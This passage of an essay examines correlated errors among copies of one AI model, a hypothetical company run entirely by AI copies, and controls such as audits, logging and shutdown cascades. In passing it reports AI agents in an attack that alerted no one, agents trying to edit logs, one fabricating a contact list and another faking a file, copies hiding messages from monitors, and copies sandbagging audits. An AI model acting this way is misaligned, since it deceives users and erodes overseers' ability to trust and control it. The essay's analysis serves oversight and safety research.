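These figures cover cases where the participant first disagreed with the majority. A single dissenter reduced switching, although the drop was not statistically significant in the income task. A three-to-two split lowered people's confidence in the income and reoffending tasks, and their accuracy did not improve significantly in any task.

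Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because these panels were more accurate than the participants. But in the income task, participants who had the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when just two were. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels human faces, names and a conversational style, which had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much people relied on the advice.

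Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied agreement among actual copies. In their experiment, 127 people discussed factual claims and questions of value with three agents that all ran on GPT-4o. On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and more slowly when only one did. When the other two agents joined the dissenter one at a time, people's confidence rose late but stayed high, as if they were receiving new evidence.

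The effects of social pressure and argument are harder to separate in this experiment than in the one by Song and colleagues, because people who faced three opponents presumably also heard more opposing arguments. Some participants became suspicious when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and they held more firmly to their original view. Others dismissed agents that supported them as "yes-men" and paid more attention to the dissenter.

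Earlier findings on robots are also mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites one repetition of Asch's conformity experiment in which people did not conform significantly to a group of robots, and another in which they did. It also describes a study in which watching one robot persuade another changed people's preferences more than direct persuasion did. An operator could therefore influence users by having one copy pretend to convince another.

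### Whether people discount agreement among copies

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment testing whether people give agreement among several agents less weight when told that the agents run on the same model. A good way to test this would be to show everyone the same five answers, telling some people that the answers came from five different models, others that they came from five copies of one model, and the rest nothing about the source.

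The closest evidence concerns people who repeat one human expert. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion from one original source as in one from several independent sources.

In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues found that people can tell the difference between one expert cited repeatedly and several experts who agree, if they see enough examples. They showed participants social media posts about genetically modified crops, each citing an expert. On one side of the debate, the posts cited the same expert every time for some participants and a different expert each time for others. After the first few posts, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. With up to ten posts, it kept rising for those who saw different experts but levelled off for those who saw the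 same one. A second experiment, in which most posts opposed the crops, had a similar result.

This is encouraging, but the researchers excluded people who failed a memory check on the experts' names, so the results mainly describe people who noticed the repetition. In another study they cite, only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent experts. A small "same model" label might therefore have little effect, especially when someone sees only three or four answers.

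The discount should be large. Suppose five advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be right on 59% of questions and all five will be wrong on one in 100,000, so only about one unanimous answer in 59,000 will be wrong. But if 30% of each adviser's errors have a shared cause, as with the three software checkers, all five will be wrong together on 3% of questions. About one unanimous answer in 23 will then be wrong, although the display will look the same to the user in both cases.

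Kim and colleagues' results showed that using models from different companies would not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of forecasting models from three companies. By the effective-number formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

People can also count evidence twice when they consult a single AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats an AI's opinion as independent of their own even though both rest partly on the same information. An investor might read an optimistic article, ask an AI that relies on the same article, and become more confident without having learned anything new.

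Some people may also discount AI opinions because they distrust AI in general. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants tended to resist wording that they thought came from an AI, but pressure to conform pushed them towards accepting it, and this pressure grew with the share of agents in the group. General distrust of AI doesn't solve the problem of copies, because it leads people to reject good advice as well as repeated advice.

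### Weights, conversation or character

When someone says "you" to a chatbot, the word could refer to the weights, to one running instance, or to the character that the product presents. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers argues that the best answer is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the instance running on particular hardware. He calls these entities quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms he defines in a special sense.

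On this account, a conversation that moves to another server can remain the same entity as long as its memory moves too. Two conversations with one model are two entities, even if they run on the same chip. This fits users' experience, because an assistant can refer to what they said an hour ago but normally has no access to other people's conversations.

The account is harder to apply when copies share memory. During the Hugging Face incident, PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to a duplicate that also took the name PHASEONE. Their separate records suggest they were two entities, but the second used what the first had learned to continue its work. Products that store facts about a user and load them into every new conversation also make the boundary between entities less clear.

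Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out experience, and so largely avoids the interesting question of what people are interacting with. Users can find out whether an assistant remembers them without answering that question, but it matters more if they want to know whether there is anyone who could be harmed.

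Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that the better language models imitate human language, the more likely people are to see them as more human than they are. Describing them with words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" adds to the problem. He recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work. For a group of agents, this would mean asking whether the five speakers on the screen are five models or one model under five names.

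In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) explains conversation with a chatbot as a form of make-believe. The chatbot's persona could then be something like a character in a story, although people can still learn facts by talking to it. A company can keep the same persona while changing the model behind it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Users may then trust a new version because of an older version's record.

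These answers are useful for different practical questions:

| What the user might be addressing | What it has in common with other conversations | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Everything the model learned in training | Are other copies likely to make this mistake? |
| One conversation and its memory | Only what the product copies between conversations | Does it know what I said earlier? |
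| A named character | Its name, voice and manner | Why does it still seem familiar after an update? |

None of these is necessarily responsible for a mistake. If an airline's assistant promises a refund and a new conversation has no record of it, the customer needs the airline to honour the promise, whichever instance made it.

### One spokesman or many voices

A system with many agents can give the user a single answer through a spokesman or show what each agent concluded. A spokesman is easier to follow and makes the group's official answer clear. But it can hide how close the agents' vote was, and whoever writes its summary can influence every user.

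Showing people every adviser's answer can make a reliable panel of AI advisers look unreliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would visibly disagree. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. But all 20 agree only 12% of the time, and exactly one dissents 27% of the time. In the remaining 61% of cases, each side has at least two advisers.

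If advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel will show this kind of split at least as often as its majority is right. This happens with six advisers who are each right 60% of the time, or 14 who are each right 70% of the time. At 80% accuracy or above, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split.

Users may also find a vote hard to interpret. Suppose 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, split eight to six on a question with two equally likely answers. Each vote changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, and six votes on each side cancel out. The two remaining votes give odds of

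(7/3)² = 5.4 to 1

in favour of the majority, or a probability of about 84%. Two advisers who agree provide exactly the same evidence, although "two out of two" looks much more convincing than "eight out of 14".

Panels of copies usually show less disagreement than panels of independent advisers, as did the correlated panels that Sasahara and colleagues simulated. A panel of copies can therefore look more reassuring while giving the user less information. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing a panel's rate of disagreement with the rate expected from independent advisers. If the panel's rate is still too low after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, its members probably share errors.

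| | One spokesman | Every adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What users can see | The group's official answer | How the advisers split |
| What they may miss | The size of the majority and the reasons for dissent | A model or source that the advisers share |
| Likely mistake | Trusting a narrow majority as much as a large one | Distrusting a sound majority, or taking copies' agreement as confirmation |

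A better interface could give one recommendation, along with the size of the majority that supports it and the strongest objection to it. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest organising the reasons so that users can compare them easily. Lee and Lee would also show whether the agents share tools, memory or sources, and when they are repeating the same evidence.

Another option is to show disagreement within one model's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people judge whether used cars are overpriced. The researchers query one model in separate calls about different kinds of evidence, such as a car's photographs and its listed details, so that people can see when the evaluations conflict. An error in the model could still affect every evaluation.

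Even a good display can't show a mistake that every adviser shares. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning when a situation is new or ambiguous, and checking answers by a different method, such as human review or fixed rules. In the hospital, a pharmacist or a program that enforces maximum doses could catch an error that all 50 tablet computers would repeat.

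## A company run by copies of one AI, and who would govern it

In the hospital example, a pharmacist could catch a dangerous dose that every copy of the AI recommended. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company with no human staff to catch such an error. AIs do all the work and management, and many are copies of one original. They share aims and knowledge much more closely than the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so the company would be a unified collective in the full sense.

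Patel developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI. He was only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such companies will work. The economics blog Marginal Revolution called it "important throughout" in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*. The essay assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can do.

### How the company would work

No company today can hire a thousand people as good as its best engineer. If that engineer were an AI, the company could make as many copies, with the same skills and judgement, as it had chips to run. It could also afford to train the original in far more depth than any human employee, because the cost would be spread across all the copies. A team that had worked well together could be worth copying too.

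Patel expects an even bigger change in management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but AI copies of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and answer every customer's message.

A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw. It could read their summaries, directly take in the numbers inside their networks, or have particular insights written into its weights. It would keep sending out distilled copies, each specialised in one kind of work, and absorbing what they learned. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for it. The central AI would use some of that computing to simulate how regulators and rivals might respond to a plan.

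An AI company could also evolve by copying successful departments exactly, and it might give more money and computing power to the departments that did best. Human companies struggle to reproduce their culture because they can't copy their people.

Such companies would probably grow very large. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist to avoid the cost of arranging every piece of work on the open market, and copies of one AI could communicate with very little time or effort. But Patel doesn't think one company must take over the whole economy. A planner needs some outside measure of success, and profits and losses would still provide it.

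Patel also claims that the company would have no principal-agent problem, because copies of the chief executive would all want what the chief executive wants. This problem arises when someone works on another person's behalf but has different aims or knows more. For example, a manager might protect a failing department to keep their job.

### What the owners could see, verify and stop

The problem would then move to the top of the company. Patel expects an "intensified" conflict between the AIs, which know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who know "roughly nothing". The essay does not work out a remedy.

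| | Board of an ordinary company | Board of Patel's company |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Managers' reports, and whatever employees choose to tell it | The central AI's reports, and messages that may be unreadable |
| How it can verify a report | Ask another manager or visit a site | Compare it with bank records, customers' accounts and an outside audit |
| How it can stop a bad plan | Dismiss the chief executive and promote a deputy | Switch off the AI, although every deputy is a copy of it |

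If the copies wrote as much as 200,000 people who each produce 10,000 words a day, they would write 500 billion words in a year of 250 working days. Directors who read 5,000 pages a year would see about 2.5 million words, or one in 200,000, and the central AI would have selected and written most of those. The directors would see none of what the copies exchanged as internal numbers instead of words.

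Profit is a useful check because it depends on customers outside the company, but it is much weaker than Lean's check on the Navier–Stokes proof. A company can make money for years while breaking the law or neglecting a danger, and a board that looks only at profit won't discover the problem until the company is fined or an accident happens.

The owners would still have the legal right to switch off the AI running the company, but they might be very reluctant to do so because only the AI would know how the business worked. A board that dismisses a human chief executive can keep the other employees, who remember what the suppliers agreed to and which machine tends to break. Patel's board would have to restart the same AI, buy another one that didn't know the business, or close the company.

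### Whether one AI could know enough

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek set out a classic objection to central planning. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that the board could never get that information, because much of it is what people know about their own time and place. For example, a shipper may know that a truck leaving this afternoon is half-empty, but that knowledge is worthless by tomorrow.

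In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reconsider this argument for the case of powerful AI. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. A manager can raise the café's income by working to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, and works harder at this if some of the income will go to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to ask whether the headquarters or the managers should own the cafés.

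The answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when the headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, is the share of the effort's value that a manager who owned the café could obtain without the headquarters. The parties divide income according to what each adds to every possible partnership, which gives a weight of one-sixth to a manager's partnership with the headquarters and one-half to the manager working alone. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive if

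λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could obtain 20% of the value on their own, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60%. It can also be better below 60%, because owning the cafés gives headquarters more reason to invest.

Hayek's objection changes the result. Suppose only the local manager can use the local knowledge, and a café earns nothing without it. If headquarters owns both cafés but has an agreement with only one manager, it gains nothing from the other café. Joint direction then has no advantage in that part of the calculation, and the chain does better if the managers own the cafés.

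Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that a company can move and copy, and can process more data than any human planner. A shopkeeper may once have been the only person who knew that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such habits in its sales records. The first calculation then applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The early evidence they find is largely consistent with this, but it predates AI as capable as Patel assumes.

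The case for central control in Patel's company may be even stronger than the model suggests. Human managers need a share of the income to make the effort worthwhile, but an AI copy that already had the same aim as the company would not.

A central AI would still lack some knowledge. A supplier has good reason to hide the lowest price it would accept, and its own AI would presumably hide it too. Customers often don't know what they would pay for a new product until someone offers it. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* adds that dispersed knowledge consists of incomplete and contradictory perspectives. A central AI that merged its copies' reports into one view might therefore lose disagreements that would have revealed a mistake. Patel in effect concedes part of Hayek's point by relying on profits and losses. One AI might know enough to run a very large company but still need a market outside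 that company.

### Whether copies would keep one aim

Even exact copies can end up with conflicting aims, as in the example of the retailer, or put their own tasks first, as one agent did during the Hugging Face incident. Patel's plan for departments to evolve could make such conflicts worse. Suppose half the departments give honest forecasts and half exaggerate, and in each round the central AI raises the exaggerators' budgets by 20% and cuts the honest departments' budgets by the same percentage. After five rounds, the exaggerators control 88% of the money, although nobody intended to favor exaggeration.

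In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of influence an adaptation pressure, in which repeated interactions favour whatever strategy gains the most, whether or not the people in charge approve of it. Their report, written for the Australian government, follows up their 2025 work on groups of agents within one organisation.

They also give reasons to doubt Patel's expectation of "approximately no miscommunication". In one study they cite, about a third of the failures in groups of agents came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. In another, with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the earlier mistakes. These agents communicated in ordinary text, and copies that exchanged internal numbers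 might lose less detail. But the second finding is a concern for a company in which one central AI makes the plans.

Shared memory can also preserve a mistake. In the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. In Patel's company, the central AI could absorb a similar false belief from one copy and pass it to every copy it made afterwards.

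Researchers call an AI aligned if it acts according to human values. Bariach and Law (2026) warn in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a collective. It would be at least as serious for an owner if the copies did keep one aim but it differed slightly from the owner's, because no dissenting employee would be there to point this out.

### Whoever controls the weights

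The owners could lose control of the company, but they could also use it to gain too much control over everyone else. Someone who wants a large human organisation to do something illegal needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 employees, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 95%. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between. But the Hugging Face attack suggests that having many agents gives little protection by itself, since none of the roughly 700 agents that took part alerted a person.

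*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to governments. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI could remove that need if a leader had a workforce of personally loyal AIs, if someone secretly trained a loyalty into the AIs, or if only a few people had access to the most capable systems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, writing about economics, similarly warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

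Using identical copies could also help here. If a model reliably refuses illegal orders, every copy would refuse them, so nobody could staff a department with copies willing to obey. This protection would last only as long as no single person could retrain the model or rewrite its system prompt, and an employee at xAI has already done the latter.

This makes it hard to guard against both dangers at once. A single off switch helps an owner stop a company that escapes their control, but a single set of controls also gives a bad owner full power over the company. Each proposal below should therefore be judged by its effect on both dangers.

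### Using different models

The simplest way to break up a monoculture is to use several models. Reid and colleagues recommend this, especially where one model checks another. An intruder who altered one model would then not control the whole workforce.

The evidence for using several AI providers is mixed. In Kohli's simulated market, more providers limited the damage from a compromised one but hardly reduced the price falls that ordinary selling caused. In the AI Village, the false belief about the contact list spread even though the agents came from different companies.

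A November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguishes concentration, in which many organisations depend on one provider, from correlation, in which separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, designs or decision logic (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Using several suppliers mainly helps with concentration. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report draws on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists and does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It is therefore only weak evidence of how large the risk is, though it is good evidence of what insurers worry about.

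Using different models would also take away much of the advantage of Patel's company. Different models can't exchange internal numbers as easily as copies can, and maintaining several takes more work. Average performance could fall too. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) describes how employees who defer to the same model become more accurate on average but share the errors that remain. Hatmi cites an analysis of 379 experimental conditions in which AI raised individuals' creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of the group's work by 0.86. Those figures are for people who use AI, but a company made of AIs would face a similar trade-off. If it gave up its best model in some departments, it would do slightly worse in most weeks but be better protected in a rare bad one.

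A cheaper compromise is to run most of the company on one model and use a different one, with human auditors, for a few jobs such as approving large payments. This keeps most of the benefits of copying, but the checkers have to understand the business well enough to notice a problem.

### Names and records for every copy

A log that records only that "the purchasing AI" did something is of little use if the company has 10,000 purchasing AIs. Reid and colleagues therefore want each instance to have a lasting identifier linked to a named person who is accountable for it. The company would log each instance's actions, the messages it passed on and its intermediate results, so that investigators could trace a bad payment back to the copy that misread an invoice.

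Even with a perfect log, investigators may be unable to identify a culprit. If 50 copies each delay one payment to the same supplier by a week, the supplier may go bankrupt although every delay was reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and say that only the group as a whole can then be held to account. This is a reason to make a person responsible for each area of the business in advance.

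Mature standards for identifiers already exist for use within one company. They are much harder to use among strangers, because no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. On Moltbook, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. Someone with many false identities can make one agent look like many satisfied customers.

Keeping records also reduces customers' privacy, because a complete log of the company's work includes whatever they told it. The agents must not be able to edit the log, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

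### Limits on messages and numbers

Davenport's proposed limit of fewer than ten agents per person would rule out Patel's company. Less drastic limits restrict what copies can send one another, how many can run and how long they last.

Reid and colleagues consider structured messages among the most useful controls. In their example, an employee asks a chatbot to book a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a plain sentence. The booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the booking agent would see that the departure airport and cabin class were blank, and would ask for them. But a form has fields only for what its designer thought of, so it would also block some of the rich exchange on which Patel's company depends.

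Requiring copies to write to one another in readable language would help the board and its auditors, and it might reduce efficiency less than it seems. In a footnote, Patel suggests that companies may prefer discrete symbols to raw internal numbers, because compressing a thought into a short message helps separate the insight from the noise. But the symbols need not form a human language, so the company might gain this benefit without becoming easier to supervise.

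Monitoring can also make messages less honest. If training penalises copies for what a monitor catches, the copies may learn to hide information in innocent-looking text. A program that rewords each message before delivery blocks many but not all of these signals.

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed limits on whole markets of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which has it alone. Testing each agent separately would then miss it. The paper proposes sandbox economies, in which agents trade behind a boundary under rules for auditing, reputation and oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may first have to prove themselves behind a completely sealed boundary.

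No large trial has tested this design. A sealed company can't buy, sell or answer customers, so it earns nothing, and its agents may meet conditions outside that the test didn't include. Opening the boundary gradually reduces that problem but gives the agents more ways to escape.

### Audits and insurance

An outside auditor could examine the company's records and test the people who supervise it. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known mistakes to the decisions sent to human reviewers and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers stop 60 of 100 false invoices, the board gets evidence about its own control that it could not get from the central AI's reports.

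Audits are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. One successful break-in shows that the copies can break in, but repeated failures may mean only that the testers did not find the right method or that the copies held back. The auditor also needs tools that do not run on the company's own model, for the reasons that troubled the investigators at OpenAI. Giving auditors wide access also exposes trade secrets. In Patel's account, these would make up most of the company's value, because any rival could copy equally good workers.

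Insurers have a financial reason to look closely at whether the companies they cover depend on the same AI. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. The insurer will pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, more than 20 companies will claim in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies depend on one AI and a single fault causes every loss, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

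Zurich and the university therefore treat insurability as a test of whether a risk is still manageable. They count rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions among the early warning signs. Cueto notes that insurers such as QBE and Beazley had so far mostly clarified how their existing policies apply to AI, without adding exclusions. This is mildly reassuring, but prices can't provide early warning of a kind of loss that nobody has seen. The report puts such losses in a separate zone for risks whose causes and scale can hardly be determined in advance, and suggests that governments may have to share them, as some do for terrorism.

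### A stop that reaches every copy

Switching off the central AI would not necessarily stop the company. Suppose the central AI has ten agents under it, each of which started ten more, and so on through four levels, for a total of 11,110. If one of the first ten fails to pass on the order to stop, the 1,110 agents below it keep working with nobody in charge.

Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent pass a shutdown order on to the agents it started. As a backup, the company can give agents a fixed lifespan and cap their number and spending. It could also give each copy a permit that expired every hour, so that any copy the order missed would lose access to the company's systems within an hour. But permits that expire quickly work poorly for long-running agents, and if the service that renewed them broke down, the whole company would stop.

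Stopping the AI deliberately is also disruptive when no human staff can take over. Zurich and the university recommend that organisations test whether they can override AI decisions, keep critical work going and switch to alternatives. For Patel's company, that would mean paying for people or a second system that it rarely used. It could at least stop in stages, first blocking new contracts and large payments while the copies that run a power station or a pharmacy carried on under supervision.

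Pausing a company run by copies of one AI takes power away from whoever runs it, while changing the AI's instructions gives someone power, so the two need different rules. Several parties, such as the board, an auditor and a regulator, could each be allowed to order a short pause, but several of them would have to agree before anyone could change the weights or the system prompt. This would make a secret takeover harder without slowing an emergency stop. It would also lead to false alarms. If five parties each ordered a mistaken pause once in ten years, the company would stop needlessly about every two years.

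Competition could discourage companies from pausing their AI. Bariach and Law imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and the other ten bring home the catch, so fewer boats will turn back next time. Similarly, a company that pauses its AI whenever something looks wrong may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives among agents as in the agents themselves. They cite the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people escape a lawless state by giving up some freedoms to a sovereign. An authority that could stop every AI company would need powers like a sovereign's, and the kind of people Davidson and colleagues fear would want to control it.

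No authority exists to stop a failure that spreads across several companies' AI systems. Reid and colleagues point out that stock exchanges have circuit breakers and software registries can withdraw a bad update, but no single operator can halt such a failure. Nobody has brought the operators together to arrange a joint stop, and it is unclear who would be liable for the business that others lost during the stop.
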